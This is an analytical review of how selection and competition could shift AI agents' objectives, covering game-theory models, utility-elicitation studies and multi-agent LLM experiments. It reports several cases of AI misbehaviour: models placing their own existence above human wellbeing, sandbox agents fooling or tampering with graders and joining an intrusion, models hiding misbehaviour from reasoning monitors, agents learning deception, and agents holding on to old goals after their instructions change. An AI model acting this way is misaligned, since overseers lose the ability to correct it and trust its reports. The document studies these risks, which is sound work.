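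McAvoy and colleagues found similar benefits in games where the best outcome requires taking turns. In one such game, over 99% of selfish pairs settled on a payoff of 1 each, while over 99% of pairs with one fairness-minded learner reached 1.25 each. But in the *stag hunt*, where cooperating is best only if the other agent cooperates too, even two fairness-minded learners could get stuck in mutual defection, because their payoffs were already equal and neither could raise the total alone.

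The learning rules then competed with each other. When agents changed their learning rule about as often as their strategy, selection favoured selfish learning. When they changed their learning rule more slowly, other rules regularly displaced selfish learning. A fairness-minded learner takes losses while its partner adapts, so it needs enough time to recover them. Developers who replace an agent's objective after a few bad deals may therefore select for selfishness even in games where a patient agent would do better.

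These simulations make learning easier than it would be in a real market. The program calculates exactly what each new strategy would earn against the partner's current one, whereas a trading agent would have to estimate this from a limited number of deals. An agent's behaviour also reveals its objective only in situations it has already faced. A hundred honest small deals don't show what an agent would do in one deal worth more than all of them together.

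### How readable AI objectives are now

A developer's published specification is the easiest source to consult, but it describes the objective the developer intended, so it would be the same whether or not the model had drifted from it. The owner's prompt is more specific but has similar limits. In Project Deal, for example, an agent that read another agent's instructions to bargain hard could have expected tougher bargaining than it met.

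Questioning the model gives more direct evidence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, NeurIPS 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They repeated the questions, changing the order of the options. They then looked for a single scale of values that would explain the answers and tested it on comparisons they had set aside.

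For GPT-4o, the scale predicted 92% of these comparisons correctly, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. More capable models generally gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being, despite measures to control their behaviour.

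Reading a model's objective from its answers requires the answers to be consistent, but consistency doesn't show that the model acts on that objective. Choosing between two sentences has no consequences for the model, and a value scale for general outcomes doesn't measure how much an agent cares about the other side's profit in a negotiation. The method is also slow, because by default it needs roughly 180,000 answers for 500 outcomes (about 9,000 comparisons, with 20 answers to each). A trading agent couldn't do this before making an offer, though an independent tester could do it once and publish the results. If those results affected what deals a model got, the model or its developer would have a reason to make the answers look good.

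Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity instead. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple statistical tools that predict a quantity from that activity, to recover the values they had inferred from the model's answers. The probes were close to chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but for one with 70 billion they predicted preferences nearly as well as the scale fitted to the answers. This suggests that larger models represent these values internally. But the researchers trained the probes on the models' answers, so if those answers were misleading, the probes could learn to predict the wrong values. Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which the developer of a closed model has but a rival's agent normally doesn't.

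Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show why an agent made an offer. It helps only if it reflects what drives the choice. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Since the questionnaire results improved with capability, more capable models may become easier to read through questionnaires but harder to read through their written reasoning.

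## Whether selection can move AI objectives away from the developer's specification

Even if agents could read each other's objectives perfectly, objectives would evolve only if something copied the successful ones. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many copies each one leaves, and copies must resemble their originals. The conditions don't mention genes, so AI systems can meet them too. But *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) stresses that these conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them to varying degrees.

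### Where copying happens

AI systems could meet the conditions in at least three places.

| | What varies | What carries over | Who chooses | One round takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Responses to the same task | The model's weights | The developer, through a scorer | Minutes |
| Prompts and agent configurations | Wording, tools and settings | Text and code | Owners, or a program acting for them | Minutes to weeks |
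| Choice between models | Competing models and versions | Data, methods and sometimes weights | Customers and developers | Months |

Reinforcement learning usually reshapes one model instead of copying successful individuals. The model tries many responses, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the better-rated ones more likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a version closer to the evolutionary models, in which a training loop runs many instances of a model, carries those that earned a reward into the next round and drops the rest.

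Training scores only what a model does, so it selects between objectives only where they lead to different behaviour. A model whose objective is to help customers and one whose objective is to get a high score may give the same answers throughout training. In that case the scores can't favour either objective, and which one develops depends on what the network learns most easily.

A prompt can state an objective explicitly, and its copies are exact unless someone rewrites it. Software can also automate the copying. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) mentions FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use AI to generate solutions, evaluate them and keep the improved ones, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which extends this process to AI agents. But copying an instruction doesn't guarantee that the objective is copied too, because the same words may affect the next model differently.

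Boudry and Friederich point out that ordinary markets meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since products vary, descend from earlier products and survive if people buy them. However, customers choose a model mainly for its price and the quality of its work, and its objectives come with it. A spiteful model could spread because it is the best programmer, or a generous one could disappear because it is slow.

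An objective spreads faster when copying happens more often. Suppose firms in the two-firm market are copied in proportion to their earnings, and 1% of them have the stable spiteful weight of −1/3 while the rest are egoists. The spiteful firms earn 8% more at first and make up half the population after about 64 rounds. If owners copy prompts every week, this takes about 15 months. If each round is instead the release of a new model every four months, it takes 21 years, and the market will have changed many times by then. Selection works much faster if owners copy only the top performers, but small advantages are still more likely to spread through prompts than through the choice between models.

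### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that selection will then make them selfish. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument, there will be many AI systems, some will do better than others, and people will keep and copy the features of the successful ones. In nature, selection usually favours creatures that preserve themselves and gather resources. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where others return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold between humans and superior AI systems. He also expects AI generations to pass much faster than biological ones.

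In one of his examples, two companies give their agents different rules. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law would help and go unnoticed. Competitors then have a reason to copy it, even if none of them wanted agents that break the law.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Even two trading agents that care about each other's profits as much as their own (α = 1) could be selfish in this sense if they keep prices high at their customers' expense. Evidence that selection makes agents altruistic toward each other therefore doesn't show that it will make them good for people.

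*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more cautious claim. It lists selection pressures among seven factors that can cause groups of AI agents to fail. It describes these pressures as aspects of training, and of selection by deployers and users, that can lead to undesirable behaviour. It distinguishes undesirable dispositions that come from competition, undesirable dispositions that come from human data, and undesirable capabilities. For example, a model could learn vengefulness from human text without having competed with other agents.

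Hammond and colleagues also object that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. Such tests would miss any objective that succeeds because of how other agents react to it, such as a firm's visible spite. They suggest testing agents against diverse partners, designing training environments with selection in mind, and simulating selection pressures directly.

### Domesticated and feral AI

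Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that AI would therefore become selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has made many dogs meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI evolves, but his prediction that AI will become selfish assumes blind selection, in which nobody chooses what to keep.

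They also argue that AI development differs from typical natural selection. Natural selection mostly works on small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring, whereas developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. This borrowing makes it harder for a successful model's objective to spread along with its abilities, because a company can adopt a rival's training method and still train its model to its own specification.

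Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. The result depends on what the breeders want and what they can see. A dog breeder notices when a dog bites, but an owner who copies the most profitable prompts doesn't need to know why they are profitable. In the two-firm market, the most profitable prompt may be a spiteful one. Copying prompts for profit resembles what Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to change it. Human control over copying therefore prevents drift only if people select for the specified objective itself, rather than for a result that other objectives can also produce.

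A capable AI system might also learn what its developers select for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so hiding can't explain how it became selfish. They add that selection could produce selfishness only if it increased over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Their point about origins is sound, but selfishness could arise in other ways. Rewording an objective could change it slightly, and rivals' reactions could give the new version an advantage before anyone had a reason to hide it.

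In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their earlier paper warning about "evolvable AI". *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) says that paper distinguishes "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Breeder settings resemble domestication, while ecosystem settings resemble what Boudry and Friederich call going feral, when AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that Müller and his co-authors also argue that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape, and compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

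The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things. He finds this concern better founded than the theory that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. But in his commentary on the paper, he called the paper's view of how close this danger is "overstated".

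Müller and colleagues answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is an argument for acting early, not evidence that AI systems are close to evolving without control. The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to apply without thresholds, so Rana and Singh want regulators to measure how able a whole deployment is to evolve, in addition to testing the model's capabilities and biases.

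Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, questions the focus on selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues cite it among the warnings that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market shows how selection can do harm without selfish motives. The agents that gave cheap, wrong answers resembled Hendrycks's selfish agents, although none pursued its own interest.

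### When all copies face the same uncertain reward

Selection can favour unexpected behaviour even when agents don't affect each other. In Brennan and colleagues' model, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions for all copies. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

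Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, more than a copy using any other strategy. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average.

If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

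log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The lineage's growth rate is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore splits its copies in the same proportions as rewards are split in the environment. Each copy then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

The table shows what happens to a lineage over ten generations if eight of them reward the task and each successful copy leaves two copies (m = 2).

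| Share choosing the task | Growth factor when the task pays | Growth factor when conduct pays | Size after ten generations | Success rate per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 times the start | 50% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.9 times the start | 68% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.4 times the start | 74% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 | Extinct | 80% |

Mixing spreads risk, as a portfolio of investments does, and it helps only because all copies share the same risk. If each copy faced its own draw, a large lineage that always chose the task would grow by a factor of 1.6 each generation, and no mixture would do better. If the copies share a draw in only half of the generations, the best mixture has 88% of them choosing the task. Real failures also rarely eliminate every copy that made the wrong choice. Brennan and colleagues show that if unsuccessful copies can leave some descendants, always taking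 the same action can be best.

In the model, users can undermine a developer's specification through what they reward. If the developer specifies that agents must always follow a rule, but users reward breaking it 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage breaks it 80% of the time. Brennan and colleagues point out that selection acts only on what agents do, whatever their objectives.

The agents in this model don't inspect each other's goals. The rewarded action doesn't depend on what the copies choose, so an agent can't gain by making others give way, cooperate or retaliate. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether visible objectives lead to spite or altruism, although shared risk could operate alongside those mechanisms.

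### How task-only training undoes learned conduct

Developers often train or test agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where an automated scorer may check only whether they completed the task. Under such a scorer, a lineage grows fastest if every copy always chooses the task, even when this breaks a rule. Brennan and colleagues connect this to an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, which scored roughly 1,200 agents only on whether they captured a piece of text from a target program. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and much of the agents' activity aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the grading system. But some agents refused or showed restraint, and the researchers caution that these observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

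To study how long good conduct lasts, they model an agent that learns by counting. In each kind of situation, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + times the task was rewarded) / (2 + times the situation came up)

After 100 situations in which people rewarded only conduct, the agent breaks the rule about 1% of the time. Then it enters a sandbox that rewards only the task. After n situations there, it breaks the rule with probability (1 + n)/(102 + n). This probability reaches one half at n = 100, which equals the number of earlier situations.

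The first violation comes much sooner. If an evaluator checks one decision each time the situation comes up, a violation becomes more likely than not within 12 sandbox lessons. The chance of a violation in the nth lesson is roughly n/100, so the expected total after n lessons is roughly n²/200. More training in conduct delays the first violation only in proportion to the square root of the amount of training.

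| Lessons in conduct | Sandbox lessons until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Sandbox lessons until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

After long training in conduct, the first violation comes about ten times sooner among 100 instances than with a single instance, so a large deployment reveals the problem earlier.

Agents that forget lose their good conduct even faster. Suppose each new lesson moves an agent's probability of choosing the task a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Then seven sandbox lessons are enough to make the agent break the rule at least half the time, no matter how long people trained it in conduct.

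Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks that learned to predict which action the environment would reward. A network that kept training on its entire history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox lessons per situation. Networks that trained only on their newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 lessons per situation. Another network that kept its full history, but learned to repeat its own rewarded actions, never began to break the rule. The networks were far simpler than language models, and the researchers propose a similar experiment with an open-weight language model to test whether the results still hold.

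In the theoretical model, the agent keeps the same two objectives, and training changes only how often it follows each one when they conflict. The results therefore show that later training can undo a learned balance between objectives, but not that it gives an agent a new objective.

### What could hold an objective in place

Developers can compare their agents with the specification and retrain or replace those that depart from it. Correction doesn't have to be perfect to work. Suppose agents with a departing objective leave 8% more copies than other agents, like rare spiteful firms in the two-firm market. If the developer finds and resets a share c of them in each round, they spread only if

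1.08(1 − c) > 1

Resetting more than 7.4% of the agents with this objective per round is therefore enough to stop their growth. But if the developer catches only 5% of the agents with a harder-to-detect version, that version still grows by 2.6% per round, so imperfect control can select for objectives that escape detection.

If spite benefits an agent only when rivals can see it in the agent's objectives, the developer has a good chance of seeing it too. Spite that spreads through selection on relative success can stay hidden, so the developer is more likely to miss it when correcting the agent's objectives.

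Correction also fails if the developer measures the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* shows that searching harder makes agents adapt faster to a wrong evaluation target without correcting the error. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Even accurate retraining takes time, since the counting agent needs about as many lessons in conduct as it had in the sandbox to stop breaking the rule most of the time. A developer also can't retrain copies it doesn't control, such as models that others have downloaded.

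A *fixed prohibition* rules out an action whatever the agent later experiences. In Brennan and colleagues' model, no amount of sandbox training can undo one. But a written instruction counts as a prohibition only if the agent never breaks it. A large but fixed weight on good conduct is not a prohibition, because an agent that also responds to the value of the task will break the rule if the task becomes valuable enough.

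Selection eliminates agents that always obey a prohibition if the prohibition is sometimes wrong. If people reward the forbidden action in 5% of the situations where the rule applies, and only rewarded copies survive, a lineage that never takes the action lasts for 20 such situations on average. An agent that can learn to break the rule may not do much better if it starts out strongly inclined to obey. In a simulated deployment of 100 instances, agents whose starting belief against the action was as strong as 10,000 observations had a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 such situations, compared with 92% for agents with a weak starting belief.

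Many objectives also can't be ruled out by forbidding an action. For example, a rule against the extra 12.5% that spiteful firms supply in the two-firm market would also stop a firm from supplying more when it had good reason to expect higher demand.

The remaining option is to make compliance more profitable than deviation, so that selection favours the specified objective. In the two-firm market, a rare spiteful firm earns 0.009 more per meeting than egoists earn among themselves, so a platform could remove this advantage with an average fine slightly above that amount. If the platform detects spite in only one meeting out of ten, each fine must be ten times as large, or about three quarters of what the firm earns in a meeting.

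This approach works only while someone keeps paying for compliance. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, warns that the human behaviour that sustains alignment may not survive selection. For example, firms that pay extra for well-behaved agents may lose business to firms that don't. Lo and Zhao find that AI's dependence on humans gives people some protection, even when it doesn't produce enough alignment for human populations to grow. Once AI systems can keep growing without human help, less aligned systems can eventually crowd out aligned ones.

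## Experiments on selection and inheritance among language-model agents

Most arguments about selection on AI agents rest on theoretical models. Since 2024, a few research groups have tested selection by letting language-model agents compete over many rounds, with the successful ones shaping the next round. Depending on the experiment, successful agents pass on a system prompt, a strategy written as advice, or a label such as "selfish". Most of the theory about spite and commitment assumes that agents can read each other's objectives, but few of these experiments allow that.

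### Selection on prompts alone

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, agents with reworded copies of profitable prompts replaced bankrupt agents. The agents didn't interact and couldn't see each other's prompts or results, which makes the market a clean test of selection. All 20 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also reworded the prompts. The prompts descended from two sentences telling the model that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its answer with a tool. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

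Agents started with a balance of 1,000 units and earned 100 for each answer. In the market that fined errors, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37%, the average agent lost 215 units per round, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. In the last round, the average agent gained 70 units. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. Average use fell from 309 tokens per answer to 160, so the average agent was still losing money when the experiment ended.

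| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost 500 | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

All figures are averages of ten runs. The last row is a *neutral control*, which earlier experiments of this kind lacked. A change over many rounds doesn't show that selection caused it, because a model that rewords prompts may tend to make certain changes, such as adding advice to work carefully. These changes accumulate with every rewording, even without selection, an effect called *mutation bias*. To measure it, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random in each round and replaced them with reworded copies of agents also chosen at random.

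Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in this condition. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs (p = 0.117 after correcting for the paper's twelve tests), so it may be due to chance, though the researchers don't rule out some bias.

The market that punished errors improved by 57 percentage points and the control by 29, so the bias, if it is real, could explain up to half of the market's improvement. The true share is probably smaller, because the control replaced agents nearly three times as often and so reworded prompts more. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the control, but token use was not significantly higher, so the experiment doesn't show that selection made the market's agents write more.

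The control strengthens the result for the market that charged for tokens. Rewording alone raised accuracy, if anything, so the market's final accuracy of 10% should be compared with the control's 67%, not with the 37% at the start. The agents' ancestry also points to strong selection. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, where an average of 6.7 founding lines survived.

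Accuracy fell, even though wrong answers were not rewarded, because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. Across 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the control (0.78), so it comes from how the model works and not from the market. Prompts in the token market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

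Objectives could change in the same indirect way. For example, customers who choose a model for its price also select its objectives. Pilgrim and colleagues expect many such links to be harder to anticipate than the link between working and accuracy, which researchers already knew about.

The experiment used one model and one type of task, with settings the researchers had adjusted in a pilot. The agents couldn't affect each other's earnings, so an unusual prompt could never gain by making other agents give way. The results show that selection can change prompts within 25 rounds, but they provide no evidence about which motives would spread among agents that respond to each other.

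### Strategies passed on as advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied agents that do respond to each other. Twelve agents played the *Donor Game* in pairs for 12 rounds. In each round, one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never give anything back to its donor. Donors could benefit from giving only through *indirect reciprocity*, in which agents help those who have helped others.

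Donors saw how the recipient had recently behaved. According to a standard result, a rule of helping only agents with a good record can resist free riders if

qb > c

Here c is what the donor gives up, b is what the recipient gains, and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. Since b was twice c in this game, cooperation was possible only if donors knew the record more than half the time. They did, but meeting this condition does not guarantee cooperation.

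In each of ten generations, the six richest agents stayed after the game, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined them. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude agents wrote increasingly complex rules for punishing free riders, including checks on how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o agents became more distrustful. Letting agents spend resources to punish each other raised earnings only in the Claude populations. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending partly on the strategies the first agents wrote.

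The agents inherited strategies, not objectives, since every agent had the same instruction to finish with as many units as possible. They also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for selection, which the arithmetic agents couldn't do. The experiment had no neutral control, in which survivors are chosen at random, so it can't show how much of the change came from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the change may instead reflect how each model rewrites advice. Claude's populations might have become just as generous under random selection.

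Keeping the richest half also rewards agents for outscoring each other, which in theory favours spite. With twelve agents this pressure is weak, and ten generations gave it little time to overcome each model's existing tendencies.

### Cooperation in pairs and collapse in large groups

In two experiments from 2026, language models wrote complete strategies and then translated them into code, which allows long simulations to run with little compute. The experiments led to opposite conclusions about cooperation.

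Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve agents, each with one of these attitudes, played 1,000-round matches in pairs. They saw their opponent's moves but not its attitude. Selection followed a *Moran process*, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. A copy inherits the original agent's attitude and draws its strategies from the set written for that attitude. The simulation continued until all twelve agents had the same attitude.

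If payoffs made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which provides a baseline without extra runs. With four agents of each attitude, aggression would therefore win a third of the time, but it won between 2% and 27% of runs across twelve combinations of model and prompting style. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten combinations and the neutral one in the other two. Even when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression won between 12% and 65% of runs, below the 67% expected by chance.

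An aggressive agent gains little over 1,000 rounds against a partner that retaliates. Aggressive agents using GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies earned about 1.08 points per round against cooperative agents, which earned 3 among themselves. The cooperative agents' advantage was fragile. When 10% of moves flipped by accident and eight agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents won between 52% and 77% of runs, close to the benchmark. Having a model criticise and revise its own strategies also helped aggressive agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and equal starting shares, it raised their win rate from 2% to 23%.

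*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users. Each user's agent ran a strategy written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. The agents played 20-round games anonymously in groups of 4 or 64, and each saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round.

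After playing, each user compared payoffs with a random other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Users who copied therefore learned each other's attitudes, but the agents never did. Imitation was quite noisy. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, a user had a 52.5% chance of copying someone who earned 0.1 more and a 47.5% chance of copying someone who earned 0.1 less. This small difference had large effects over 2,000 generations.

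The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that regrows if they leave enough of it. The table gives average results for the last 100 generations. Earnings are on a scale where 0% is the lowest total a group could get and 100% is the highest.

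| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Earnings, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random changes of attitude were equally likely in either direction, so without selection about half the users would have had the collective attitude on average. In groups of 64, selection clearly worked against the collective attitude in every game.

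These labels are a rough guide to what the agents did. In tests of the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time and Claude's 68%. The researchers used four different words to ask for the collective attitude, which were "collective", "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". In the common pool game, all three models wrote strategies for "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three words. A user who copies a one-word instruction may therefore get a different objective from the one the word suggests.

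Users also copied the attitude and the model together, which creates another correlation between traits. In the common pool game with groups of four, Gemini did well with either attitude, and 84% of users ended up with Gemini. When the researchers made imitation four times as sensitive to payoffs, the share of users with the collective attitude fell from 56% to 12%, but earnings rose from 91% to 94%. The selfish attitude had spread along with a model that managed the resource well in small groups.

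### Group size, selection rule and model

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that the two results conflict and leaves open whether population size or the selection rule explains why. Population size alone is unlikely to explain it, because Willis and colleagues always simulated 512 users, and the collective attitude remained common in two of the three games when those users' agents played in groups of four. The number of agents playing together matters more. When the researchers varied it and kept the models and the imitation rule the same, larger groups ended up with fewer collective users and lower earnings in all three games.

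Group size can have this effect in several ways. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 2/n in a group of n. Contributing therefore costs it 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, so the larger group also faces a harder dilemma. Retaliation is also less precise in an anonymous group than in a pair, because an agent that stops cooperating punishes everyone instead of just the partner that defected.

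Willis and colleagues themselves point to a third effect. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and these groups earn enough to make the collective attitude worth copying. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four and practically never in groups of 64. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2 in groups of 64 would make contributing cost 0.5 again, and any remaining decline would have to come from the other two effects.

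There is less evidence on the selection rule, because neither experiment ran both rules on the same game. But Willis and colleagues varied how strongly payoffs influenced imitation. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the collective share was 23% at the weakest setting and 4% at the strongest, and large groups earned less than small ones at every setting. Since a Moran process also spreads whatever earns more, it would probably not have sustained cooperation in these groups.

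The way success spreads among agents can still matter. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents fish from a shared lake without telling them how their catch would affect the stock. Some agents started with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones. Agents could vote on a norm for the whole group and learn from peers who earned more. They saw reports of their peers' results and adjusted their own behaviour, rather than copying strategies directly.

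With neither imitation nor voting, these societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Imitation alone raised this to 17.6 rounds, and voting alone to 27.1. The researchers suggest that imitators, especially those who start out selfish, may copy whoever has had a good catch recently and so deplete the lake.

The choice of model also had a large effect in that experiment, accounting for 28% of the variation in survival time when fish were plentiful, compared with 2% for the initial mix of altruistic and selfish norms. But differences between models can't explain the disagreement between the two 2026 experiments, because both included GPT-5.4 Mini. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for pairs, aggression won only 2% of runs under the standard prompt with equal starting shares. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk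 game. The two experiments worded the attitudes differently, which may explain some of the gap, but the most likely explanation for most of it is that agents in the first played long matches against a single partner, while agents in the second played short games in an anonymous crowd.

Which company made a model doesn't predict how it will behave, either. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative of the three Vallinder and Hughes tested, but the company's later GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

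### Competitive pressure without a population

Competition can also change agents when nobody copies the winners. Pilgrim and colleagues describe two experiments of this kind. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to compete for an audience's approval, and the agents' harmful behaviour also increased. The training rewarded approval, so the harm appears to be another correlated trait, this time in a model's weights instead of its prompt.

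In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their own system instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent inherited instructions only from its earlier self, and its own judgement of what had worked replaced selection. Unlike the arithmetic agents, these agents could deliberately try to win. Misrepresentation presumably worked because whoever awarded the contracts couldn't check the claims, much as a mimic benefits when its partners can't verify its objective.

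An agent can drift from its instructions even without competition. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt instructed them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually shifted towards reducing emissions. The newer models kept pursuing profit for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

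The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving money away from the specified goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 did so in all the tests. The system prompt stated the correct goal throughout, so checking the prompt alone would not have revealed the drift.

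Some of this may be poor execution rather than a changed objective. In a longer test, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell what their predecessor had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Spelling out that requirement also allowed GPT-5-mini to recover fully after taking over, which suggests that its earlier lapses came from an ambiguous instruction. The transcript's effect differed in a second environment, where agents prioritised patients in an emergency room, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

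Another experiment tested whether developers can correct an agent that keeps its history. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the experimenters changed its system prompt to tell it to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. Replacing the prompt may therefore fail to reset an agent's objective unless the developer also clears its history.

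### Agents that can read each other's code

The buyers and sellers that Erdogan and colleagues tested could learn each other's valuations, but nothing passed from one generation to the next. The agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* can read each other's programs, which is closer to what the theory assumes. The researchers first tested whether language models understand such programs by showing them 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

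The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was not simply recognising labels. Programs that make random choices were harder for models to predict. The test covered only one kind of opponent, a partner that never defects, and predicting how a program treats that partner is easier than working out how it would respond to every rival.

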